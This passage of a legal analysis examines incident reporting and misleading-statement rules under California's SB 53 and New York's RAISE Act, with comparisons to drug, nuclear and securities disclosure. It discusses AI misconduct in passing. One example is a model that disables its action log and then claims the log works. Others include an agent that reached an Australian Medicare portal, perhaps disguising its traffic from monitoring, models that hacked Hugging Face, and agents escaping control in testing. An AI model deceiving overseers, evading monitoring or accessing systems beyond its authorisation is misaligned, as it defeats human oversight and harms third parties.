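Deciding what caused an injury takes some judgment, but courts and insurers do it every day, and evidence can prove the answer wrong. A claim about causation would qualify as "factual" under the Fifth Circuit's definition. Deciding whether a risk has increased is closer to assigning the risk ratings that are likely to fail *Zauderer* review. If a model running inside a company disables a log of its own actions and then outputs a message that the log is working, the company can report both facts without giving an opinion. But to decide whether the statute applies, the company must also decide whether the behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

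The developer must state this judgment explicitly, because the report must give "the reasons the incident qualifies". A death is reason enough, but for deception the developer has to write that its own model has become more dangerous, in a filing to an agency that works alongside the Attorney General, who enforces the act. But a developer that honestly concludes that the risk has not increased does not have to report the deception.

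### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident". New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer that has already warned the police of an imminent danger must still send New York's office the 72-hour report.

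These phrases matter most for deception. California's wording leaves unclear whether a company discovers the incident when it sees the model's behavior or when it concludes that the behavior shows increased risk. On the second reading, a slow internal review would postpone the deadline. New York avoids this problem because the reporting period can begin before the company reaches that conclusion.

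New York's wording is better regulation, but it gives a developer a stronger speech claim. The state could seek to penalize a company for not reporting a danger that the company did not believe existed, if the state thinks the facts supported a reasonable belief that it did. Courts would probably accept this if the duty depended on a plain fact, such as a death, but they may be less willing when the disagreement is about how to predict a catastrophe. Both states allow a developer to amend its report later, so a company can file a cautious first version and correct it.

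### Drug, nuclear and cyber reports

Other industries already report incidents to federal agencies on short deadlines. SB 53 is partly modeled on these systems. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a state working group that recommended "adverse event reporting", the term drug regulators use. The rules differ in how much judgment they require and whether the agency publishes the results.

| Industry | Deadline and trigger | Judgment required | Publication |
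|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 15 days after the maker learns of a serious side effect that the label does not list | Little: the maker must report even if it doubts that the drug was responsible | The agency publishes a database |
| Nuclear power plants | One hour after declaring an emergency; four or eight hours for other listed events; written report within 60 days | Substantial: one trigger is a condition that significantly degrades plant safety | The agency publishes reports |
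| Critical infrastructure (cyber) | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Some: whether the incident is serious enough to qualify | Exempt from federal records requests |

The drug rule shows how a state can avoid most of the compelled-opinion problem. If a patient has a stroke while taking a new medicine, the maker must report the stroke to the Food and Drug Administration, but it need not say that the drug caused the stroke, and the report does not count as an admission that it did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable disclaimer. The states could easily add one, which would address a developer's complaint that the filing forces it to condemn its own product.

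The nuclear rule is the better comparison for the deception trigger because plant operators must decide whether a fault significantly degrades safety, even if nothing has leaked and nobody is hurt. Their written report must also assess the consequences of the event. Engineers can disagree about those judgments, but the reports have long been a routine part of running a plant.

Long practice helps a state less than it might seem, because companies have rarely challenged such duties as compelled speech, and few decisions explain why they are valid. Drug makers and reactor operators also need government approval to do business, and they accept reporting duties in return. Frontier developers need no license in any of the three states, though New York and Illinois require ownership statements.

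Congress created the cyber rule in 2022 and left the details to regulations from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The rule most resembles the RAISE Act, with the same 72-hour period and a similar reference to reasonable belief. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if the developer then sends nothing to the state. Once a suitable federal rule exists, this option would help California show that its law goes no further than necessary.

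### Why the Fourth and Fifth Amendments rarely help a company

A developer might also argue that a compulsory filing is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Corporations have Fourth Amendment rights, but weaker ones than individuals. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a federal order requiring salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier court decree. The Court required only that the agency have authority to ask, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. A short report about a defined incident should easily meet that standard.

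A Fourth Amendment claim is stronger against bulk demands. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York City ordinance that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts and their listings every month. The ordinance covered a very large number of people, most of whom the city had no reason to suspect. Companies also file internal-use summaries regularly, but these contain a company's conclusions about its own models, not its customers' records. NetChoice made a Fourth Amendment claim in its suit over California's children's code, but the trial judge did not rule on it because the speech claim was enough to block the law.

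The Fifth Amendment privilege against being forced to testify against oneself in a criminal case does not protect corporations. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that even an employee who might incriminate himself cannot use the privilege to withhold a company's records. An engineer could still refuse to give personal testimony that would expose him to prosecution, but the company would then have to find someone else to write the report. The penalties in the AI laws are also civil rather than criminal.

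The same amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can be property. Full Value also made a takings claim and lost. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a secret keeps its value when a company discloses it to someone who has a duty to protect it. The fund had also passed the $100 million threshold after the filing rule was in force, so it could not have expected to avoid the rule.

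An AI developer's claim would be weaker still for an incident report, since a short description of an event need not reveal how a model works. The claim would become serious only if the state published or leaked details that competitors could use. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from documents they publish, but that clause does not mention filings with the state, so companies depend on officials to protect trade secrets there.

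### A Medicare portal in Australia

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The company told the government on 10 September. SB 53 was in force at the time and has no exception for events abroad. New York law required no report because the RAISE Act was not in force.

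SB 53 would probably not have required a report either. The agent entered someone else's system, so the incident did not involve theft of OpenAI's model weights. Unauthorized access to a website can amount to a cyberattack, but a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The trigger for losing control of a model requires death or bodily injury. Unless the access caused such harm, only the deception trigger could apply.

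Whether that trigger applies depends on how the agent reached the portal. If it followed a link and used a login page that its instructions did not rule out, it did not deceive anyone at OpenAI. If it disguised its traffic to get past the company's monitoring, OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company could reasonably have said no if the agent was looking for data to complete a harmless task. That answer would have been harder to justify if the agent had hidden its actions repeatedly, especially after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

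If the incident qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew enough to start the reporting period. The dates below show how each law's deadline would apply, including New York's if it had been in force.

| Date on which the company discovered a qualifying incident | SB 53 deadline (15 days) | RAISE Act deadline (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 16 August | 4 August |
| 26 August | 10 September | 29 August |
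| 31 August | 15 September | 3 September |

A report on 10 September would therefore have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. OpenAI would also have had to send it to the Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's rule, the report would have been late for any discovery in August, unless the evidence of deception emerged only in September, since the company might not have had grounds for a reasonable belief until then.

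The same event might still have appeared in a confidential summary. If the agent was working inside the company and OpenAI assessed whether its behavior posed a catastrophic risk, SB 53 required OpenAI to send the state a summary of that assessment on its next filing date. That date could be up to three months away, or longer if OpenAI had set its own reasonable schedule. But the summary does not have to describe each incident that the assessment covered, so the state might have learned only that OpenAI considered the risk low.

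California could cover such cases with a more factual trigger, for example by requiring a report whenever a developer learns that its model has accessed a computer system outside the environment the developer authorized. The developer would report what the model entered, when and for how long, without having to predict a catastrophe. Such a rule would produce many more reports, including trivial ones, and would need an exception for ordinary web browsing. But a developer could dispute the facts of a case without disputing the state's view of AI risk.

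## Can a state punish false or misleading statements about AI safety?

SB 53 also penalizes false or misleading statements that developers choose to make. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" posed by their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The section exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

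Lawmakers added that exemption late, at about the same time they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The RAISE Act contains the same ban and exemption. It also lets New York's new office fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to correct false information in its ownership statement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

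A ban on false statements restricts speech rather than compelling it, so *Zauderer* review does not apply. Whether the speech is commercial still matters, because the state can restrict misleading commercial speech almost freely but has much less power over other falsehoods.

### Which falsehoods the First Amendment protects

A false advertisement fails the first step of *Central Hudson*, so the state can punish it without proving a substantial interest or a good fit. For example, a state can punish a carmaker for advertising 50 miles per gallon for a car that gets 30. But the Supreme Court has said that a state may not ban a statement outright if it is only potentially misleading and a clarification would cure the problem.

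Noncommercial falsehoods get more protection than commercial ones. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a water district board member, told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. The Supreme Court struck down the act by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

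Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that false statements have no constitutional protection. He accepted laws against fraud, defamation, perjury and lies to officials, which target a particular harm, but the Stolen Valor Act covered a lie told to anyone for any reason, even in a private conversation at home. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, supplied the other two votes. He would have applied intermediate scrutiny to laws against lies about easily checked facts, but he thought laws against false claims about subjects such as history and the social sciences called for strict scrutiny. He suggested that Congress could write a narrower act, for example by requiring proof that the lie was material or caused a specific harm.

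SB 53 is closer to the narrower law that Breyer described. It covers few speakers and one subject, and it reaches only material statements. A false incident report to the Office of Emergency Services would be the easiest case for the state, because it is a lie to officials. A false blog post would be harder, because the state can seek a penalty even if nobody paid for anything or was harmed.

California can also distinguish *Alvarez* because outsiders cannot expose a false safety claim as easily as a false claim to a medal. Kennedy thought the government could answer false medal claims by publishing a list of recipients, and Alvarez's lie soon brought him public ridicule. But an AI developer holds the test results and monitoring logs that outsiders would need to check its safety claims.

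### The safeguards in a fraud case

*Riley*, the 1988 case about charity fundraisers, left states free to prosecute fraud. The Supreme Court explained what such a prosecution requires in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003). Telemarketing Associates raised about $7 million for a veterans' charity and kept 85 cents of every dollar. Illinois alleged that callers had told donors much more would reach the charity, and one donor said the caller had promised 90 percent or more. The Illinois courts dismissed the case because earlier rulings barred states from capping fundraisers' fees.

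The Supreme Court unanimously revived Illinois's suit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg distinguished a law against high fees from a suit over a particular lie. She emphasized that a false statement alone did not create liability under Illinois law, and that the state bore the full burden of proving several demanding points. These requirements gave honest fundraisers the breathing room that the First Amendment demands. SB 53 has few of them, and California's general Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, has even fewer.

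| | Illinois fraud claim in *Madigan* | SB 53's ban | Unfair Competition Law, as applied to misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's state of mind | Knew that the statement was false | Liable unless the statement was both sincere and reasonable | Irrelevant |
| Intent to mislead | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Effect on listeners | Must have deceived them | None required | Likely deception is enough |
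| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Not specified; probably the ordinary civil standard | Ordinary civil standard |

SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption doesn't protect a company that sincerely believed a statement but was careless in making it, so the act imposes liability for something like negligence. A court may also require the developer to prove that it qualifies, because the party claiming an exception usually bears that burden.

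None of this is a problem for commercial speech, because states have long punished misleading advertisements without proof of intent. For other speech, SB 53 falls short of the safeguards in *Madigan*. The Court upheld a suit that had all of those safeguards but did not say that each one was necessary, so the minimum remains uncertain. A state court could reduce the risk by reading the ban to cover only statements that the company knew were false or made recklessly. Federal judges are more reluctant to narrow a state's law this way.

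### Nike's answer to its critics

The leading California decision on classification is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s, journalists and labor groups accused Nike's contractors in Asia of underpaying and abusing workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers received at least the legal wage and that its rules protected them from abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its false advertising law, claiming that these statements were untrue.

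Two lower courts dismissed the suit against Nike because they considered its statements part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. It looked at who was speaking, to whom and about what. Nike was a seller addressing buyers and people likely to influence them, and it was describing its own business to protect its sales. The majority said that Nike's views on globalization, or on how much responsibility American companies should bear for foreign factories, would still have full protection.

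Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked liability for any error in its replies. AI companies would face the same imbalance, since SB 53 does not cover campaigners who exaggerate a model's dangers. But the majority had good reason to treat the two sides differently, because Nike knew more about its factories than its critics did and could check its facts before publishing.

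The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties settled. *Kasky* therefore binds California's state courts but not federal judges. The Attorney General can bring a penalty action in state court, where *Kasky* would help him argue that a developer's factual claims about its safety practices are commercial speech. A developer that sued first in federal court could rely on *X Corp.* However, the panel in that case mainly protected a company's opinions about its policies and accepted that the policies themselves may be commercial speech.

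A company that persuades a court that safety reports are noncommercial speech gains stronger First Amendment protection both against having to write them and for mistakes in them. California can more easily defend both the reporting requirement and penalties for mistakes if the reports are commercial speech.

### When an opinion misleads

Many claims about AI safety are opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how an opinion can mislead without being provably false. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in an offering document that it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued.

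Justice Kagan held that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still create liability in three situations:

- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. The company is liable if the competitors have the technology too.
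- It leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading to a reasonable investor. An executive who says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer may mislead, and so may one who knows that the government disagrees.

Kagan added that a speaker does not have to mention every fact that points the other way, and that investors who sue must identify the particular facts omitted. She also noted that investors expect more care in a formal offering document than in an off-the-cuff remark.

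*Omnicare* interpreted a securities statute, not the First Amendment, so it does not settle what a state may punish. But SB 53 uses similar wording, and a court would probably borrow the reasoning. A state could then punish some opinions that are too subjective for *Zauderer* review. For example, California might have trouble compelling Anthropic to rate the risk of misalignment, but it could penalize a "low" rating that the company's staff did not believe.

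### A published test score

A state can most easily police statements such as the scores in a model's transparency report. If a developer reports 3 successes in 10 attempts but its records show 6, the score is false, and anyone with the records can prove it.

Accurate scores can mislead too. If a developer ran the same attack test three times, with 0, 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts, and published only the first result, the figure would be true, but readers would assume it was the whole result. A developer would also mislead readers by publishing only the lowest of METR's three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and leaving out the scoring rule behind it.

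The exemption protects an honest mistake, such as a software bug that miscounted successes, if the company checked its work with reasonable care. It would not protect a company that learned of the bug and repeated the figure. Even if a court classified the report as noncommercial speech, Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez* would favor the state here, since a score is a verifiable fact and the ban covers only material misstatements.

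### A chief executive's forecast of disaster

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, collects such forecasts. It cites Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

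SB 53 would probably not reach either remark, because its ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's own frontier models, and these forecasts concern AI in general. If no disaster happened, that would not disprove Amodei's estimate either, because a disaster with a 25 percent chance of happening usually does not happen.

If a chief executive said that the company's next model had a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe, the ban would apply, but the state would have to show that the executive did not believe the figure, attached a false fact to it ("our tests show"), or hid its basis. A personal guess offered in an interview implies little about its basis. Because the speech is close to the center of a political debate, a court would probably give it full protection under *Kasky* as well as *Alvarez*. A prosecutor might reply that a frightening forecast advertises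 a powerful product, but that theory would treat most public warnings from industry as advertisements.

Reassuring forecasts are more exposed to liability. A company that tells corporate customers its model poses almost no danger is trying to sell the model. If an internal memo puts the risk at one in four, the statement is misleading under whichever of *Omnicare*'s grounds fits the evidence, and the state could treat it as ordinary deceptive marketing.

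The ban might also discourage frank warnings. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because any statement might count as misleading. That worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, where companies can lawfully stay silent, but weaker for the required documents, which must discuss the subject. The exemption also helps, though it would help more if it required only sincerity.

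Companies also have reason to keep quiet because plaintiffs can use even true warnings against them. In the November complaint, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint says that the executives "are not wrong" about the danger and uses their warnings as evidence that they knowingly build hazardous systems. Private parties cannot sue over a breach of SB 53's reporting duties, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The Unfair Competition Law does allow private suits, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that object to a future danger.

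### A claim to have followed the framework

A claim of compliance has already led to a public dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of violating SB 53, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The group said the rating should have triggered special safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

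OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that its framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability was accompanied by long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

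The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the episode among several in which, the group says, companies did not keep commitments that conflicted with releasing a model.

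If OpenAI failed to apply the promised safeguards, it would have broken the duty to follow its framework. That duty regulates conduct, so the state could penalize the failure without relying on anything OpenAI said. OpenAI's statement of confidence could be a second violation, but it resembles Omnicare's stated belief that its contracts were lawful, so an error about what the framework required would not by itself make the statement misleading.

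OpenAI's disclosures help it on that point, because they told readers that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Its position would be much worse if the advisory group had never considered the question, or had disagreed. But a framework does little to bind a company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favor on the day of release. A court could reasonably ask what the company's employees understood the wording to mean before they tested the model.

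The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Calvin and The Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's highest danger level, "critical", which requires safeguards before development can continue. As of late November 2026, no news outlet had reported a penalty action under SB 53's own enforcement clause.

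### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over its safety claims on 16 November 2026, but mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice.

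The older law is useful to the state because it has no exemption for reasonable good faith and does not require a link to catastrophic risk. Such a link could be hard to prove, since the public record shows no injuries from the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could argue that its promises about its test environments had nothing to do with mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The older law also lets the state seek the surrender of profits and an order changing OpenAI's practices.

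IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One defendant would need to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading message, which could raise the total quickly.

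The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state says the company broke its own internal policies and later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

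Other states are using general deception laws in the same way. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Altman of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, and a bipartisan group of eight states sued in October over harm to users, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Those claims concern a consumer product, so they fit easily within commercial speech. California's claim is less usual because it concerns research that customers never see. *Kasky* makes it plausible, since Nike's statements in that case were about factories its customers never saw.

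Some of the assurances are also easier for the state to challenge than others. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that the state can check against the logs. "Robust" monitoring is closer to an opinion, and the state would have to show that OpenAI knew of failures that undercut it. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it makes little difference whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If a court instead treated the assurances as noncommercial speech and required the safeguards of *Madigan*, the state would have to prove that OpenAI had seen the signs and made the assurances anyway.

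## Do securities and industrial-hazard disclosure rules support AI risk reports?

American companies already have to disclose many risks. Listed companies describe the risks to their business in annual reports. Chemical makers send hazard sheets to their customers, factories report how much of each toxic substance they release, and plants that store dangerous chemicals estimate how far a poisonous cloud would travel in the worst accident. In defending SB 53, California can argue that AI risk reports continue this practice, and that striking down the requirement to produce them would endanger the older disclosure rules too.

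Courts have disagreed about this argument. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* review and lifted an injunction against a Vermont law that required labels on fluorescent lamps and some other products. The labels had to tell buyers that the products contained mercury and needed special disposal. The court listed other programs that compel disclosure, including securities filings, toxic-release reports and workplace hazard notices, and warned that a stricter test would expose them all to challenge.

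The D.C. Circuit was less persuaded by the comparison to securities disclosure in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Judge Sri Srinivasan, dissenting, pointed out that companies selling securities make "all sorts of disclosures" and that nobody sees a serious First Amendment problem. Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the majority, cited Charles Dickens in replying that a practice is not right merely because it exists.

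Judge Randolph had a point, since a disclosure duty may survive for decades only because nobody sues. But long practice has some legal weight, because the Supreme Court in *NIFLA* declined to question long-accepted health and safety warnings. The AI laws are too new for that protection, so their defenders have to show that AI reports resemble the older disclosures in ways that matter to judges.

### Why securities disclosure gets extra latitude

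Judge Laurence Silberman (1988) gave the fullest explanation in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Wall Street Publishing Institute*, a D.C. Circuit case about *Stock Market Magazine*. Each issue carried seven or eight articles that praised particular companies as investments. According to the SEC, the companies or their publicists wrote some of the articles, and the companies paid the writers' fees for others. The companies also bought reprints and advertising space. Federal law requires anyone paid by a company to describe its shares to disclose the payment, and the SEC sought an injunction to enforce that rule.

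Judge Silberman doubted that the articles were commercial speech, since they looked like ordinary magazine stories, but he concluded that the government could regulate them. He reasoned that when the government extensively regulates an industry, what companies say often bears directly on the government's economic goals, and that the government could not regulate the securities market if speech used to sell shares had full protection. He therefore called for only "limited First Amendment scrutiny". If a rule was part of an overall regulatory scheme, a court would not have to apply *Central Hudson*'s requirement to weigh the government's particular objective.

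This reasoning probably does not apply to AI, though states would benefit greatly if it did. Judge Silberman was describing a federal system that dates from the 1930s and governs nearly every stage of selling shares. Frontier AI has no comparable system. The three state laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, so a state would have to argue that those duties are justified even without a broader regulatory system.

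The Supreme Court has also never adopted his approach. It has mentioned securities information in passing, as an example of speech that governments may regulate. In a 1985 case about investment newsletters, it avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the statute in the publisher's favor.

Judge Silberman limited compelled disclosure even in securities regulation. The SEC wanted the magazine to disclose when it had made substantial use of text that a company supplied for free. Silberman thought this would amount to supervising the editing, because officials would have to decide how much of the text an editor had kept. He allowed an order covering only clear exchanges, such as advertising bought in return for an article. He also worried that labeling an article as paid for would carry a "pejorative connotation" and drive readers away.

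### The conflict-minerals label

The D.C. Circuit considered a much harsher label in National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC. In 2010 Congress tried to reduce the income that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) made from trade in gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten. It required companies that file reports with the SEC to investigate whether their products contained such minerals from the region. Some then had to state, in a filing and on their websites, that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 the court struck down the requirement to make that statement, and in 2015 it reaffirmed its decision by two votes to one.

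Amnesty International, which had joined the case to defend the rule, relied on the magazine decision. Judge Randolph answered that the earlier case concerned misleading speech used to sell securities. If every SEC rule got lenient review, he wrote, Congress could make companies describe labor conditions in their foreign factories or the political ideologies of their directors. The SEC itself had called the minerals rule "quite different" from its usual rules because it aimed at social benefits rather than investor protection. Under this reasoning, a state could not win easier review for an AI safety report just by requiring it in a financial filing.

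The court also found too little evidence that the rule would work. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at first and at least $207 million a year after that, but it could not quantify the benefits. Judge Randolph cited reports that some companies had stopped buying from the region, which put miners out of work and may have driven some to join the rebels. A state defending AI reports could avoid this objection by claiming only to inform people, as Oregon did in *Stolfi*.

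The court also objected to the term "conflict free" itself. It called the term a metaphor that made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if the company condemned the war and had only the most indirect connection to it. The court held that defining the term by statute did not make the label constitutional, because otherwise a state could define "fair trade" and make companies announce that their products did not qualify.

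SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because developers reach their own conclusions. The manufacturers had suggested letting companies use their own language as a less restrictive alternative, and the court faulted the SEC for not explaining why that would not work. But SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them, which is closer to forcing an admission.

The manufacturers had no First Amendment objection to the rest of the minerals report, and the court ruled only on the label. Companies still had to investigate where their minerals came from and report on the inquiry, so the decision does not show that a state may never require a company to report on a dangerous or shameful subject.

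### A company's reasons for buying its own shares

The Fifth Circuit was more favorable to the SEC in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups had challenged an SEC rule that required companies to report each quarter on their daily purchases of their own shares and give the reason for them. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fifth Circuit grants Chamber's petition for review of buyback rule* (2023), they argued among other things that having to give a reason violated the First Amendment.

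Judge Jerry Smith (2023), who later wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion on cigarette warnings, rejected that argument for the court. He applied *Zauderer* review even though the rule did not correct misleading advertising, and he treated a company's reason for buying back its shares as purely factual and uncontroversial. One defense of this view is that a company's motive is a fact about the company. Board minutes may show that it bought shares to raise its earnings per share, even if the public disagrees about buybacks.

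The same reasoning would cover some of an AI developer's explanations. If a company says that it delayed a model because a test suggested dangerous biological knowledge, internal records can confirm or contradict the statement. The reasoning would apply less well to forecasts, because records can show that a company honestly expected no harm but not that it was right.

The buyback case is a weaker precedent than it looks because the court's speech ruling did not change the result. The Chamber won anyway because the SEC had not responded adequately to its comments or properly assessed the rule's costs and benefits. Perkins Coie's *Fifth Circuit Orders SEC to Fix "Arbitrary & Capricious" Share Repurchase Rule* reports that the court gave the agency 30 days to repair the defects. The SEC did not, and the court threw out the rule on 19 December 2023.

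Footnotes in a JD Supra commentary show that the opinion also relied on the Fifth Circuit's decision upholding Texas's social media law, which the Supreme Court set aside the next year. And judges in the Ninth Circuit would have to reconcile the buyback ruling with *X Corp.*

### The federal climate rule

The SEC's climate rule could have led to a ruling on whether the government may require risk reports in securities filings, but that now seems unlikely. The agency adopted the rule in March 2024. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the rule would have required companies to describe their material climate risks and how they manage them, and to explain any scenario analysis, which estimates how a business would fare under different assumed futures. Larger companies would also have had to report their emissions if these were material.

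Opponents sued almost immediately, and the cases went to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024 until the court finished its review, and the rule has never taken effect. On 27 March 2025 the agency voted to stop defending it. On 12 September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the litigation on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defense. The SEC proposed to repeal the rule on 29 May 2026. Until the repeal is final, the rule remains in the regulations but suspended.

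The SEC justified repealing its climate rule mainly by arguing that Congress never authorized it and that it was bad policy. If the repeal goes through on those grounds, the court will probably never rule on the speech question. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates doubt the repeal is legal, but a suit against it would mainly concern the agency's powers and reasoning.

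In comments on the repeal, the New Civil Liberties Alliance objects that companies would have to guess what regulations the government might impose, how consumers would respond and how courts would rule (*NCLA Tells SEC*, 2026). One of the group's lawyers also calls the rule a backdoor attempt to cut emissions. An AI developer could likewise call SB 53 a backdoor attempt to require safeguards, since a company that must publish its safeguards will feel pressure to have some. However, most disclosure rules put some pressure on companies, including the rule that makes restaurants print calories, so that pressure alone cannot make a rule unconstitutional.

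Repealing the climate rule would leave in place the general duty to disclose climate risks that matter to investors. Unlike the climate rule, this duty does not single out a subject. A listed company must describe the main factors that make its shares risky, and its managers decide whether those include floods, lawsuits or a shortage of engineers. The duty already covers AI, so a listed developer that thought its models could cause ruinous liability would have to warn its investors.

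That warning would be a poor substitute for a safety report. Companies without publicly traded securities generally don't have to file annual reports. The duty also depends on how a danger affects investors, so a model that could help a stranger make a weapon becomes relevant only if the consequences might affect the share price.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

Securities law also requires some predictions. In the management discussion section of their annual reports, public companies must describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their finances. No appeals court appears to have struck down that duty as compelled speech, which helps a state answer the claim that it may never require a forecast.

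Congress reduced the danger of making such forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act created a safe harbor, a protection from liability, for "forward-looking statements", such as projections of revenue and plans for future operations. It protects a company from a private suit in either of two main situations:

- The company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. A standard paragraph saying that the future is uncertain does not count.
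- The investor who sues cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present fact, financial statements prepared under accounting rules, or statements made in an initial public offering. It also doesn't prevent the SEC from bringing its own case. The climate rule would have extended the safe harbor to scenario analyses, climate targets and similar disclosures.

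SB 53 gives developers less protection than the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, since an honest but careless forecast can lead to a penalty. A legislature that wanted franker reports could copy the 1995 act's protection for forecasts. A developer might then predict that its next model would stay below its threshold for biological risk, and warn that its testers lacked laboratory tools that a skilled attacker would have. If the forecast proved wrong, the state would have to show that the company knew it was false. The protection would not cover the test score on which the developer based the forecast.

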